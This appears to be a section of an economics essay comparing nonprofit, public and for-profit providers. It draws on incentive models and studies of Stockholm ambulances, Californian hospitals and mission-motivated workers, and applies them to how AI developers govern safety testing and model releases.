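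### Will staff work harder for a nonprofit?

Legal form may also matter to employees. Francois, in *Not-for-profit Provision of Public Services*, assumes that workers care about a service and will do more than their job requires if the extra work improves it. Suppose a tester stays late to investigate a strange result. If her company responds by employing one fewer tester next year, her extra work has increased the owners' profit without improving safety. A nonprofit's managers have less reason to cut staff in this way, so she can expect her extra work to improve safety.

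Ghatak and Mueller (2010), in *Thanks for nothing?*, examine a related argument by Francois, in which the manager can rescue a task that a worker has neglected. Suppose the task costs the tester 1 in effort, she values its success at 0.8, and success earns the organisation 3. Her manager could do the task himself at a cost of 2. (These numbers are illustrative and leave out any concern the manager has for the task.) A for-profit manager gains 3 by stepping in, so the task will succeed whether or not she works. Her concern for the result then gives her no reason to make an effort, and she will work only if losing her job would leave her at least 1 worse off. A nonprofit manager who can enjoy only half of the 3 will not step in. Success then depends on her, so losing her job need leave her only 0.2 worse off.

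Ghatak and Mueller view this result negatively, because the manager saves on wages and the tester carries more of the burden, while the public gets the same service as before. In their model, nonprofits survive only when motivated workers outnumber the jobs for them. If such workers are scarce, for-profit firms offer them better terms and the nonprofits disappear.

Ghatak and Mueller deliberately leave quality out of their model, so they do not refute the argument that nonprofits have less reason to cut corners. But they find that nonprofits do even worse when a hard-working employee can fail through bad luck, because a nonprofit manager lets the job fail where a for-profit manager would step in to save it. This seems a real danger in safety testing, where even a careful tester can miss something and someone should have a reason to pay for a second look.

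### When reputation works better

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the founder makes only one sale. In *Quality, reputation and the choice of organizational form* (Vlassopoulos, 2009), he sells repeatedly to customers who learn how good the last service was. If he ever cheats them, they then pay only for the quality that a founder without a reputation would provide.

With the table's numbers, an honest for-profit founder would now provide a quality of 4 and gain 8 from every sale. If he charged for a quality of 4 but delivered 1, he would gain 12.5 from that sale but only 4 from each later one, because his best option would then be to return as a nonprofit. Honesty is the better choice if he values income from the next sale at least 53% as much as income from this one. A nonprofit founder with an equally good reputation gains 6.25 from each sale, so a patient founder prefers the for-profit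 form. Nonprofit status helps to sustain a reputation only for founders who value income from the next sale between 50% and 53% as much as income from this one.

Vlassopoulos supports his argument by pointing out that the firms with established reputations in legal advice and other professional services are for-profit, even though clients find these services hard to judge. Contract-failure theory has trouble explaining this.

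But reputation depends on customers discovering bad work, and in safety testing they may discover very little of it. Suppose we add to the model that customers notice cheating only one time in ten. The founder must then value the next sale at 92% or more of this one to stay honest. If customers notice one time in fifty, the figure rises to 98%. A company that expects its rivals to overtake it within a year or two is unlikely to be that patient.

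Anything that makes bad work more likely to be discovered helps. Vlassopoulos points out that customers can learn about it from each other or from published performance records. A developer that published the details of its tests would have more reason to do them well under either legal form.

### Who decides when to hold a model back?

The concern in Glaeser and Shleifer's model is that the founder will provide too little quality, but a release decision can be either too hasty or too cautious. Besley and Ghatak's 2017 paper, *Profit with Purpose?*, addresses choices of this kind, and Ghatak gives a simple version in his lecture. A manager chooses between a commercial action and a socially beneficial one. Everyone can see what he does, but only he knows which action was right. Besley and Ghatak use the term "mission integrity" to mean making the right trade-off between profit and social purpose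 in these circumstances.

Suppose a company has finished training a model. It earns a profit of 10 if it releases the model and 4 if it holds the model back. Holding it back also brings a social benefit of 9 if the model is dangerous and 3 if it is safe, since more testing usually improves even a safe model. These numbers are illustrative, and the table adds profit and social benefit together.

| | The model is dangerous | The model is not dangerous |
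|---|---|---|
| Release it | 10 | 10 |
| Hold it back | 13 | 7 |

If a model has a 40% chance of being dangerous, a company that always releases its models gets an average payoff of 10, and one that always holds them back gets 9.4. A manager who makes the right choice each time gets 11.2, but only if the company gives him discretion. He may misuse it, and the board cannot prove him wrong about how a model looked. If he cares only about money, he will release a dangerous model and say it looked safe, and if he cares only about safety, he will hold back a harmless one and say it looked dangerous.

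Ghatak describes nonprofits and ordinary companies as each avoiding this problem by following a rigid rule. The nonprofit always takes the social action, and the ordinary company always takes the commercial one. With these numbers, the ordinary company's rule is better when the chance of danger is below 50%, and the nonprofit's is better when it is higher. Neither rule does as well as a manager with good judgement and the right motives.

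How strong those motives should be depends on the manager's share of the profits. Suppose he owns a share s and puts a weight w on the social benefit. Holding back a model costs him 6s in lost profit. If the model is dangerous, holding it back is worth 9w to him, so he does so only if w/s is more than 2/3. If the model is safe, holding it back is worth 3w to him, so he releases it only if w/s is less than 2. He makes the right decision in both cases if w/s is between 2/3 and 2.

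A manager with a weight of 0.05 and 5% of the profits has a ratio of 1 and chooses correctly. If the company gives him another 5%, the ratio falls to 0.5 and he releases every model, even though he cares about the public as much as before. If his stake falls to 2%, the ratio is 2.5 and he holds everything back. Repeatedly rewarding leaders with shares may therefore be one cause of mission drift, a gradual move away from the stated purpose, even if no one becomes less sincere.

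The simple version assumes that the manager knows whether the model is dangerous. If he is unsure, even a manager inside the correct range can make mistakes. With these payoffs, he should hold the model back whenever he thinks the chance of danger is above 50%. A manager with a ratio of 1 does this, but one with a ratio of 0.8 holds back only above 75%, and one with a ratio of 0.7 only above about 93%. Since the evidence about a new model is rarely conclusive, a large equity stake could affect the manager's decisions considerably even if it is too small to make him release everything.

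The problem is smaller when the danger is very large. If holding back a dangerous model were worth 90 instead of 9, a manager certain of the danger would hold back at any ratio above about 0.07. So equity is most likely to corrupt close decisions.

Besley and Ghatak's solution is to choose managers who care about the mission. The example suggests that this is not enough, because the company must also match a manager's shareholding to his concern for the public, which the board can only guess at.

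### Can purpose take the place of shareholders?

A company that has chosen a motivated manager still needs a way to supervise him. In an ordinary company, shareholders can elect new directors, submit proposals and inspect the records. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so on the usual view of corporate governance we would expect its managers to be wasteful or self-serving.

Hwang and Lund argue that a clear purpose can do much of what shareholders do. It gives managers a goal, motivates employees, and gives people inside and outside the organisation a standard for holding managers to account. Removing shareholders also removes a group who might later push the organisation away from its mission. A purpose has these effects only if people believe in it, which Hwang and Lund think is more likely when the organisation visibly gives up profits. They therefore oppose forcing every company to adopt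 a purpose, because employees would learn nothing about their own employer from a purpose required by law.

Hwang and Lund can point to large, durable businesses controlled by foundations. Carlsberg, the brewer, is one, and about 1,400 such foundations account for 5–10% of economic activity in Denmark. These cases show that a company can prosper without ordinary shareholders in charge, but they are weaker evidence that it will protect the public when that is expensive. Carlsberg's customers can judge the beer by tasting it, so the company has to make it well whatever its owners want. Hwang and Lund also admit that success in anything besides profit is hard to quantify and that their evidence on it is anecdotal.

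Ownership by someone who cares about a project has some theoretical support. In work from 2001 that Ghatak summarises, he and Besley found that when contracts are incomplete, the best owner of a project with public benefits may be the party who values it most, even if that party invests nothing. An owner who cares still wants the project to succeed if the partnership breaks down, so it has reason to treat the investor well. The investor can then put in more effort with less fear of losing the reward.

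*The Organization of Social Enterprise* (Eldar 2024, working paper revised January 2026) is more sceptical about the value of nonprofit status. Eldar studies businesses that help people by dealing with them directly, such as a bakery that hires the long-term unemployed. Each person's work shows the bakery what training he needs, and the bakery profits when the training succeeds. A charity that pays for a standard course learns much less. Eldar finds that when people's needs vary widely, a founder who cares about quality will provide equally good help whether the business is a nonprofit or a for-profit. Nonprofit status improves the help mainly when needs are similar or the founder cares less about quality.

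This contradicts the prediction, which Eldar attributes to Besley and Ghatak's 2017 paper, that nonprofits suit the most highly motivated people. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since Ghatak also says that the ban on distributing profits is essential only when managers are selfish. A founder who would never cut corners doesn't need the ban to restrain him, but he might still want it to convince strangers that he won't.

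Eldar's results do not transfer easily to safety work. The bakery makes money when it does good, whereas a developer often loses money when its testers find a danger. Eldar also leaves out hospitals, nursing homes and universities, where customers have trouble observing quality, and which resemble safety testing more than the bakery does.

His proposal for certification may be more useful. Measuring how much good an enterprise does is often impossible, so he suggests certifying the simpler fact that it deals directly with the people it is meant to help. Fair-trade labels work roughly this way. An AI certifier could similarly check that an evaluator had full access to a model and no financial tie to its developer. These checks would rule out some of the reasons an evaluator might not work hard, though they would not prove that it did.

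### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation has shareholders and can pay them dividends, so the non-distribution constraint does not apply. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, the directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors meet this duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

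In the release example, a court would probably accept either choice, because the directors could give respectable reasons for both. The duty mainly helps directors who already want to hold a model back, since they can cite it to shareholders who complain about the lost profit. It does little to stop directors who want to release the model.

Enforcement is also limited, because only shareholders can sue over the balance, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a private company worth $500 billion, that is a $10 billion stake. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by a rushed release might have a claim under ordinary liability law, but could not sue the directors for failing to balance properly.

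The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit, but the statute does not require it to publish the report or have an outsider check it. The board and a majority of shareholders can also remove the public benefit from the charter, unless the charter sets a stricter requirement.

Charities face a different kind of enforcement because the state can step in on the public's behalf, which has its own risks. Hwang and Lund cite the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey and supports a school for poor children. State intervention blocked a sale of the trust's shares, and the legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff argued that this left society worse off.

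Some companies try to strengthen a public-benefit structure by limiting what shareholders can do. They may issue a class of shares with extra votes, make takeovers difficult, or put a nonprofit or trust in control, as Hwang and Lund report that OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Hwang and Lund argue that such companies come to resemble nonprofits. The mission-integrity model suggests that trustees who own no shares and care about safety would tend to hold AI models back too often. Trustees who do not care about safety would have no financial reason either to release a model or to hold it back, and the shareholders could not replace them. Under either kind of trustee, only the manager would know whether the model was dangerous.

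## Do nonprofit and public providers deliver better quality where contracts are silent?

In theory, nonprofit and public providers should do better on the aspects of quality that contracts don't specify, because their managers gain less by cutting corners. To test this, researchers need a service whose quality was not guaranteed by any contract but was measured later. Health care offers some of the best cases because public registers eventually record patients' deaths.

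Comparisons between types of owner are easy to misread. If patients of nonprofit hospitals live longer than patients of for-profit ones, the owners' incentives might be the cause, as Hart and colleagues' model of cost-cutting predicts. But nonprofit hospitals might attract conscientious nurses who would have worked just as carefully at a for-profit one, or the for-profit hospitals might admit sicker patients and treat them equally well.

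A buyer needs to know whether incentives, nurses or patients explain the difference in quality. If incentives are the cause, choosing a nonprofit gets patients better care. If the nurses are the cause, moving work to nonprofits may only move the same nurses to new employers. If the patients are the cause, the choice of owner makes no difference to care.

### Ambulances in Stockholm

The most convincing study is *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022), which compares public and private ambulances in Stockholm County, Sweden, using almost 1.1 million call-outs between 2009 and 2016. Private companies run some of the county's ambulances and a publicly owned firm runs the rest, all at public expense.

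The companies had five-year contracts that paid an almost entirely fixed sum each year. The county could fine them if crews were slow to set off or an ambulance lacked a specialist nurse, but no fine depended on whether patients survived. The county also monitored how long crews took to reach patients.

Patients cannot choose their ambulance, and dispatchers generally send the nearest available one regardless of who owns it. But private companies mainly serve the suburbs and outlying towns, where patients tend to be younger and healthier. Knutsson and Tyrefors therefore compare people who called from the same area of about 190 by 130 metres. Within such an area, which ambulance came depended largely on which crews happened to be busy.

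This adjustment reverses the result. In the raw data, patients of private ambulances were less likely to die within three years, but compared with others in the same patch, they were more likely to. The two groups within a patch also appeared similar beforehand. Of 36 characteristics, including age and earlier illnesses, only two differed by more than chance would easily explain, and both differences were tiny.

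| | Did the contract cover it? | Private ambulances compared with public ones |
|---|---|---|
| Time to set off | Yes, with fines | 8 seconds faster |
| Time to reach the patient | Monitored, without fines | 61 seconds faster |
| Patients left at home | No | 3.2 percentage points more |
| Patients admitted to hospital within a day | No | 1.2 points fewer |
| Deaths within a day | No | 0.1 points more |
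| Deaths within three years | No | 0.42 points more |

The private ambulance companies were faster, as the contract specified, but more of their patients died. Many ambulance patients are old and ill, and about 31% die within three years. The companies' patients had a death rate 0.42 percentage points higher, a relative increase of only 1.4%. But private ambulances serve about 100,000 patients a year, so this amounts to about 420 more deaths among each year's patients.

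The companies were also cheaper, at about €94 per hour of service compared with €117 for the public firm. Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that this saved the county up to €6.2 million a year. On their most cautious assumptions, the lost years of life were worth €10 million a year.

Most of the harm seems to have come from poor diagnosis. Private crews were more likely to record a vague condition such as "general other" and identified fewer cases of heart and circulatory disease. They were no worse at recognising cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss. They also left about a third more patients at home than public crews did, although this earned their employers nothing extra.

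Knutsson and Tyrefors trace these mistakes to how the companies saved money on staff. The companies' employees worked at least 17% more hours than the public firm's, for about 10% more pay. About 21% of them left each year, compared with 13% at the public firm. According to press reports, they received less training, and one company used its own staffing agency to get around the legal limit on overtime. The companies generally met the requirement to put a specialist nurse in each ambulance, but their nurses had somewhat lower school grades on average, though this estimate is imprecise. ESMOR, the detention contractor, met its staffing terms in much the same way.

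Ambulance crews in Stockholm rarely find out whether their diagnoses were right, so even a conscientious private crew would have had trouble noticing that it was sending too few patients to hospital.

### Was it the owner or the staff?

The study largely rules out differences between patients as the explanation, but it is less conclusive about staff. The result holds when Knutsson and Tyrefors look only at stations in or near the city centre, which is evidence against the possibility that the best nurses choose public stations because most of them are there. They also find that nurses move between the public firm and the private companies at similar rates in both directions, which would be surprising if good nurses strongly preferred a public employer. They describe these tests as only suggestive.

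The two explanations also overlap. Suppose a nurse leaves a company because of exhausting shifts, which the company set to save money. Her departure results from the owner's incentives as much as from her own preferences.

If Stockholm had a fixed number of good ambulance nurses, bringing every ambulance under public ownership would save few lives, because it would only spread the same nurses more thinly. Toikka, Saxell and Siikanen (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of Private Provider Entry in Social and Health Services*, find a similar pattern elsewhere. When private providers entered, private employment rose and public employment fell, with little change in the total. Total public spending also hardly changed, so the savings in Stockholm may not be typical. Stockholm's ambulances may have more room to recruit, though, since the county has about ten times as many specialist nurses as its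 ambulances employ.

A more serious weakness is that the study included only one public firm, which worked alongside three companies at first and two later. If the public firm happened to be unusually well run, the effects of good management would look like effects of public ownership. A million call-outs make the comparison between these firms very precise, but they do not help separate the effect of ownership from that of management.

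The effect on deaths also looks large for the explanation offered. Out of every 1,000 patients, private crews left 32 more at home, and about 4 more died within three years. If being left at home caused all the extra deaths, it killed about one in eight of those 32 people, although only about 12 of them would have been admitted to hospital. Knutsson and Tyrefors defend the size of the effect by citing medical studies in which prompt and proper treatment of heart disease and stroke cut deaths by 26% to 65%. But many of the patients left at home had neither condition. Either the private crews made other mistakes too, or the true effect is somewhat smaller than the estimate.

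In a Swedish article on the same research, *Privata ambulanser snabbare men fler patienter dör* ("Private ambulances faster but more patients die"), Tyrefors and Knutsson (2020) argue that writing survival into the county's contract could backfire. To avoid fines, crews might take patients to hospital unnecessarily and so overload the emergency departments. More detailed contracts would also limit the companies' freedom to save money, which was the reason for hiring them. Tyrefors and Knutsson conclude that ambulance care is poorly suited to outsourcing. Others blame the buyer's lack of expertise rather than the nature of the service, and *Procure Better*, a project at IFN, the research institute where both economists work, examines whether stricter requirements in Stockholm's tenders can solve the problem.

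### Nursing homes and prisons

No nonprofits competed for ambulance contracts in Stockholm, so the study shows only that a public firm outperformed some private companies. Knutsson and Tyrefors also cite two studies of nursing homes, by Grabowski and colleagues (2013) and Tanuseputro and colleagues (2015), in which for-profit homes performed worse than nonprofit ones.

Comparing nonprofit and for-profit homes is difficult because families choose homes and homes choose residents. A family that worries about a frail parent may look harder for a nonprofit home, which would make nonprofit homes look worse than they are. A for-profit home that avoids expensive residents would look better than it is. Grabowski and colleagues address this with an instrumental variable, something that affects which home a patient enters but has no other effect on the patient's health. Living close to a nonprofit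 home might qualify, for example. If the method works, it removes the effect of differences between residents, but it cannot show whether the nonprofit homes did better because of their owners' incentives or because of the people who chose to work there.

However, some evidence suggests that opening care to private providers can improve quality. Bergman and colleagues (2016) used data on elderly care in Sweden from 1990 to 2009 to compare changes in death rates in municipalities that opened this care to private providers with changes elsewhere. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, they found that privatisation and the competition that came with it significantly reduced mortality.

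The country and the measure of quality are the same as in the ambulance study, but the result is the opposite. Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that choice may explain the difference, because a person calling an ambulance has to take whichever one comes. An old person's family can visit several homes and avoid one that smells bad. That would fit Hart and colleagues' argument that competition can restrain a selfish provider if customers can judge the service. But Bergman and colleagues measured the effects of private ownership and competition together, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to the improvement. Public homes may have improved because they now had rivals.

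Other services show little difference between types of owner. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite a study finding that German for-profit hospitals did at least as well as public ones on common diagnoses. They also report that the few experiments with outsourcing, in services such as job placement, found very small effects, if any. *Dårligere kvalitet med private løsninger* ("Poorer quality with private solutions"), a 2025 article in Norway's medical journal, calls for more research on when outsourcing raises quality as well as cutting costs.

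Hart and colleagues built their theory around private prisons, so these should be a good place to test it. Researchers have compared reoffending rates for prisoners from private and public prisons in Florida, Minnesota, Colorado and elsewhere. But Hart and colleagues worried that badly chosen and badly trained guards would use too much force, and reoffending is a poor measure of that, because prisoners whom guards beat might reoffend no more often than anyone else. Officials also decide where prisoners serve their sentences, so if they sent the easier ones to private prisons, those prisons would look better than they were.

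### Californian hospitals and the pursuit of money

The studies so far infer providers' motives by comparing patients' results. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, tests those motives more directly by examining how hospitals reacted when treating some poor patients suddenly became profitable.

In late 1990 California began to pay extra to hospitals that treated many poor people. A hospital qualified if at least 25% of its costs came from patients who had no insurance or were on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It then received between $240 and $1,052 on top of the normal fee for each day a Medicaid patient spent there. A typical hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million a year by attracting a few more poor patients. Treating the uninsured remained about as unprofitable as before.

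If Glaeser and Shleifer are right that nonprofit managers value profits less, nonprofit hospitals should have pursued this money less eagerly than for-profit ones. Duggan followed 397 hospitals, roughly half of them nonprofit and a quarter for-profit. The table shows the share of each patient group that each type of hospital treated.

| | Medicaid patients, 1990 | Medicaid patients, 1995 | Uninsured patients, 1990 | Uninsured patients, 1995 |
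|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit hospitals | 45% | 56% | 48% | 42% |
| For-profit hospitals | 12% | 15% | 15% | 11% |
| Public hospitals | 43% | 29% | 38% | 48% |

Like for-profit hospitals, nonprofit hospitals took a larger share of the patients who had become profitable and a smaller share of those who had not. California was also extending Medicaid to more people at the time, so Duggan adjusts for where each hospital's patients lived. He then compares hospitals near or above the threshold with those far below it. The programme brought about 540 more Medicaid patients a year to for-profit hospitals near the threshold and about 700 more to nonprofits near it, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Public hospitals showed no increase.

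The programme also gave qualifying hospitals a windfall, and Duggan examined how they used it. A manager who cared about the poor might have hired more nurses or bought better equipment. For every $100 received, nonprofit hospitals added about $85 to their net worth, nearly all of it in financial assets, while for-profit hospitals added about $100. Neither type noticeably increased its spending on buildings or equipment. Duggan concludes that the managers of nonprofit hospitals are no more altruistic than those of for-profit ones.

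The public hospitals had nothing to gain from chasing the profitable patients, because local governments cut their subsidies by about $100 for every $100 that the programme paid. The fact that they did not chase these patients is therefore no evidence that their managers cared more. It does show that a government cannot improve a public provider's work by giving it money that another part of government takes away.

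Duggan makes a strong case that nonprofit status did not make hospitals indifferent to money. His conclusion about altruism is less secure, because a caring manager who doubted that the programme would last might have saved the money for years when funding was lower. The estimates are also rough. Nonprofit hospitals did not appear to increase their spending on running costs, but the margin of error includes an increase of up to about $38 for every $100 received. The estimate for for-profit hospitals is so imprecise that a large difference between the two types, in either direction, remains possible.

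His test of health outcomes has a similar limit. Infant deaths fell no faster in areas where many Medicaid births had moved from public to private hospitals. But infant deaths are rare, and a 1.4% difference between hospitals, like the one between Stockholm's ambulances, would have been much too small for this test to detect. The test also groups nonprofit and for-profit hospitals together, so it cannot show which gave better care.

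Hospitals are not typical nonprofits. Duggan notes that they receive fewer donations and less volunteer labour than most nonprofits, and earn their revenue by selling services in competition with companies. A research group funded by donations has less reason to behave like any commercial rivals it may have.

### Can competition make a nonprofit drift?

A second paper by Duggan, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2000), finds that nonprofit hospitals responded to the Californian payments more like companies when there were more for-profit hospitals in their area. Differences in the hospitals' finances do not explain this. Nonprofits' governing boards also varied by area, in a way that supports the idea that for-profit competitors make nonprofits more interested in profit.

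This looks like mission drift, and Ghatak lists such convergence among the weaknesses of nonprofits, with American health care as his example. Competition may cause this drift by leaving a hospital too little money to treat patients at a loss, or by changing who runs the hospital and what they count as success. Duggan's evidence on finances and boards favours the second explanation, which is more worrying for a funder because a grant would not reverse the change. But comparing areas cannot establish that competition causes the drift, because for-profit companies choose where to open hospitals and may prefer places where everyone was already keen on profit.

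Microfinance lenders, which make small loans to people whom banks turn away, face a similar pressure. Ghatak counts them as social enterprises, which try to earn a profit while pursuing a social purpose. One loan of $5,000 takes much less work than fifty loans of $100, so a lender that needs to cover its costs has a reason to move towards richer customers.

Rising loan sizes do not prove that a lender has drifted from its mission. Its original borrowers may have prospered and now need larger loans, or it may have added richer customers and used the profit from them to serve more of the poor. To tell drift from success, a researcher would have to check whether the lender still accepts the kind of applicant it was founded to serve. The same problem arises with the hospitals, where differences caused by a change in patients can be mistaken for a change in the provider.

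### What carries over to AI safety

Stockholm's ambulances are the closest of these cases to AI safety testing, because the buyer could easily measure speed but could hardly measure the quality of care. The Californian hospitals suggest that nonprofit status may do little to protect the work buyers can't observe when the nonprofit competes with companies for its income. But these studies are only a guide to how providers behave, because nobody can repeat them for AI. Knutsson and Tyrefors needed a million call-outs and a register of deaths to detect a difference of 1.4%. Officials eventually count the deaths in care homes too, but careless testing of AI models may leave no such record. Even if it led to a catastrophe, one disaster at one company would be very little evidence of which kind of owner is safer.

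## Do people who care about a mission work harder, and does higher pay attract the wrong ones?

Comparing types of owner rarely shows whether differences come from the owner's incentives or the character of the staff, so some economists have studied the staff directly. They have assigned workers to missions at random, or advertised the same job in different ways and compared who applied. Employers hiring for safety work face the same questions, because they may lose able people to better offers if they pay too little, but may attract people who only want the money if they pay a lot.

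### What a good outside offer does

In the basic model, an agent's effort equals her bonus plus her motivation, so a motivated agent works harder. Besley and Ghatak show that this can stop being true when she has an attractive offer from somewhere else. Leaving aside any fixed wage, a job with bonus b and motivation θ is worth (b + θ)²/2 to her. If another employer offers her a job worth u, the principal has to raise the bonus until

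b + θ = √(2u)

The left-hand side is her effort, so the outside offer now determines how hard she works, and her motivation only reduces the bonus she needs.

Suppose the outside job is worth 0.125 and the principal values success at 0.6, as in the earlier examples. An indifferent agent and one with a motivation of 0.3 both put in an effort of 0.5. The indifferent agent needs a bonus of 0.5, which leaves the principal an expected gain of 0.05. The motivated agent needs a bonus of 0.2, which leaves the principal 0.20, so he still prefers her, but only because her bonus is smaller.

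Besley and Ghatak use this effect to explain why American nonprofit hospitals began to tie their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance as managed care made the market more competitive. On their account, for-profit hospitals had become more profitable and could offer managers more, so the nonprofits had to respond.

When skilled people have many offers, motivation makes no difference to the quality of work only if somebody can verify success. If nobody can, the employer has to match the outside offer with a fixed wage, and effort falls back to θ, the agent's motivation. The motivated agent then accepts a wage of 0.08 and puts in an effort of 0.3, while the indifferent one demands 0.125 and puts in none. So when outside offers are good, motivation matters less for measurable work, such as writing software that has to pass a test, than for an open-ended search for dangerous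 behaviour.

### Who applies for a comfortable job?

A secure wage for work that nobody can check may appeal to people who want to do very little. Delfgaauw and Dur (2004), in *Incentives and Workers' Motivation in the Public Sector*, model a public employer with this problem. Some workers enjoy putting effort into public service, some are lazy, meaning they find effort unusually unpleasant in any job, and the rest are ordinary. The employer cannot tell them apart and can enforce only a low minimum of effort, such as turning up, whereas private firms can measure effort and pay for it.

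In an illustrative example of who would take a public job, a private firm pays 1 for each unit of effort. Effort e is as bad for a lazy worker as losing e² in pay, and for anyone else as losing e²/2. The public employer can enforce an effort of only 0.2, but a motivated worker gets satisfaction worth 0.5 from each unit of effort in that job, so she chooses to do more than that minimum.

| | Lowest wage the worker accepts | Effort | Wage per unit of effort |
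|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy worker | 0.29 | 0.2 | 1.45 |
| Motivated worker | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary worker | 0.52 | 0.2 | 2.60 |

The employer wants to hire only motivated workers, but any wage they would accept also attracts lazy workers, who may take jobs that motivated workers would have filled.

Low pay can keep lazy workers out of public service jobs, as policymakers often argue, but only if motivated workers are devoted enough. In this example, cutting the wage below 0.375 drives out the motivated workers and keeps the lazy ones, who have worse alternatives. A motivated worker who got 0.8 from each unit of effort would accept a wage of 0.18, which is too low for a lazy worker.

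Delfgaauw and Dur offer some evidence from a Dutch survey of people who had recently changed jobs. Among those who moved from the private sector to central government, 15.8% named workload as one of their three main reasons for leaving, compared with 1.5% of those who moved the other way. The pattern was reversed in education, where 14.5% of those entering named workload, compared with 35% of those leaving. The survey fits the idea that some people join the government for an easier life, though people who leave an exhausting job are not necessarily lazy.

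A nonprofit's staff may accept low pay because they care about the mission or because nobody else would pay them more, and an outsider cannot tell which from salaries alone. *Mission-Oriented Firms, Motivated Workers, and Screening* (Barigozzi and Burani, 2016, preliminary draft) starts from this problem and models two employers that compete for workers but can see neither their ability nor their motivation. The employer with a mission attracts fewer high-ability workers than its rival, but its workers work harder for lower wages. Barigozzi and Burani also mention cases where the mission-oriented employer gets equally able or abler workers.

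### Does believing in the mission raise output?

People choose their employers, so a survey that finds committed staff work harder may only show that hard workers like to join causes. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, avoided this problem by assigning the cause at random. Shortly before the 2012 American presidential election, they asked students about their politics. Some weeks later, 207 students spent 15 minutes addressing and stuffing campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio for either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Everyone received $20, and some also received 50 cents or a dollar for each finished letter.

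| Average number of letters | Flat pay | Flat pay plus a piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Students working for the candidate they preferred | 14.65 | 16.57 |
| Students working for the other candidate | 6.33 | 11.75 |

Across both kinds of pay, students working for a candidate they supported produced 72% more letters than those working for one they opposed. That figure exaggerates the value of enthusiasm, because part of the gap comes from opponents producing less. Compared with students who had no strong preference, supporters produced about a quarter more letters and opponents 43% fewer.

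Much of the gap came from opponents refusing to work. Between a quarter and 45% of them, depending on how they were paid, produced no letters, compared with only one supporter. Among students who did some work, supporters produced 19% more letters than opponents. Supporters who had been willing to give more money to their candidate were no more productive than other supporters, but opponents produced about 5% fewer letters for every additional $10 they would have given to the rival candidate. Employers may therefore gain more from keeping out people who object to the mission than from finding the most passionate believers.

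The piece rate closed more than two-thirds of the gap between supporters and opponents, adding 5.4 letters for opponents and only 1.9 for supporters. The basic model predicts the same increase for both. Carpenter and Gong expected the difference because they assume that the satisfaction from helping a cause diminishes as people do more. Supporters may also have been close to the limit of how fast anyone can address an envelope.

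*Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance* (Khan 2023) reports a much longer experiment than the fifteen-minute envelope task, with government health workers in 710 communities in the Haripur district of Pakistan. The workers had secure jobs and flat pay, and were supposed to visit every household each month, but their managers did not monitor the visits. Some workers attended three monthly sessions at which they watched a video of the district health officer explaining the mission and then discussed it. Others could earn a bonus of up to 2.9% of their salary for visiting more households, and a third group got both. Khan measured the results by surveying ten random households in each community every month.

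| | Households visited in a month | Other tasks, such as checks on pregnant women and children |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 35.3% | |
| Mission sessions | 41.0% | Better by 0.125 standard deviations |
| Bonus | 45.0% | No discernible change |
| Both | 42.4% | Better by 0.135 standard deviations |

The bonus had the largest effect on the task it paid for, but no visible effect on other tasks. The mission sessions improved performance on both the paid task and the others. They also increased the share of children with vaccinations, which the bonus did not. Diarrhoea fell under both the bonus and the sessions. Khan's published version (2025) also reports improvements across many tasks and in children's health.

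These results support the argument that motivation helps with work nobody pays for, and Khan tested several other explanations. Workers who received only a skills refresher course did not improve, so the sessions did not work merely by reminding people of their duties. Workers who attended the sessions did not think anyone was watching them more closely, and those who attended privately did as well as those who attended in groups.

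The mission sessions had only a modest effect, though, and workers still missed 59% of households afterwards. The bonus also did less harm than in the two-task example, where it eliminated the unmeasured work. In Haripur, performance on the other tasks stayed about the same, perhaps because the bonus was small or because workers do many of those tasks during the visits it rewards.

*Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* reports laboratory experiments in which people worked harder when their effort produced a donation to charity than when it did not, even if somebody else had chosen the charity. Most people presumably have nothing against a charity picked by a stranger, whereas the students in the letter experiment were helping a candidate they wanted to lose. In the same laboratory experiments, employers who did not care about the mission exploited the motivation of workers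 who did. A safety researcher's extra effort is therefore no evidence that her employer shares her aims.

### Does higher pay attract the wrong people?

Three experiments have also tested whether advertising a more attractive offer puts off prosocial people, meaning those who care about benefits to others. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied recruitment for a government programme in poor parts of Mexico. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied recruitment in Uganda by BRAC, a development organisation. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, worked with the government of Zambia.

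| | Mexico | Uganda | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job | Community development agent | Community health promoter | Community health assistant |
| What differed between advertisements | Monthly salary of 5,000 or 3,750 pesos | Expected earnings | Emphasis on a career or on helping the community |
| Who applied for the more attractive offer | Abler people with stronger public service motivation | More people, but fewer of the most prosocial | Abler but less prosocial people, on average |
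| Evidence about later work | None | The most prosocial stayed longer and performed better | Recruits from the career advertisements performed better |

In Uganda, women who saw higher expected earnings for a job with BRAC concluded that the job did less good for the community. *Financial Incentives as Signals* reports that the higher earnings drew 36% more applicants but discouraged the people BRAC would most have wanted. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, notes that applicants had limited information about the job. The advertised earnings were one of their few clues to what kind of job it was, especially since it combined health promotion with selling. This effect is probably weaker for a well-known safety group, because applicants can learn about its work from other sources.

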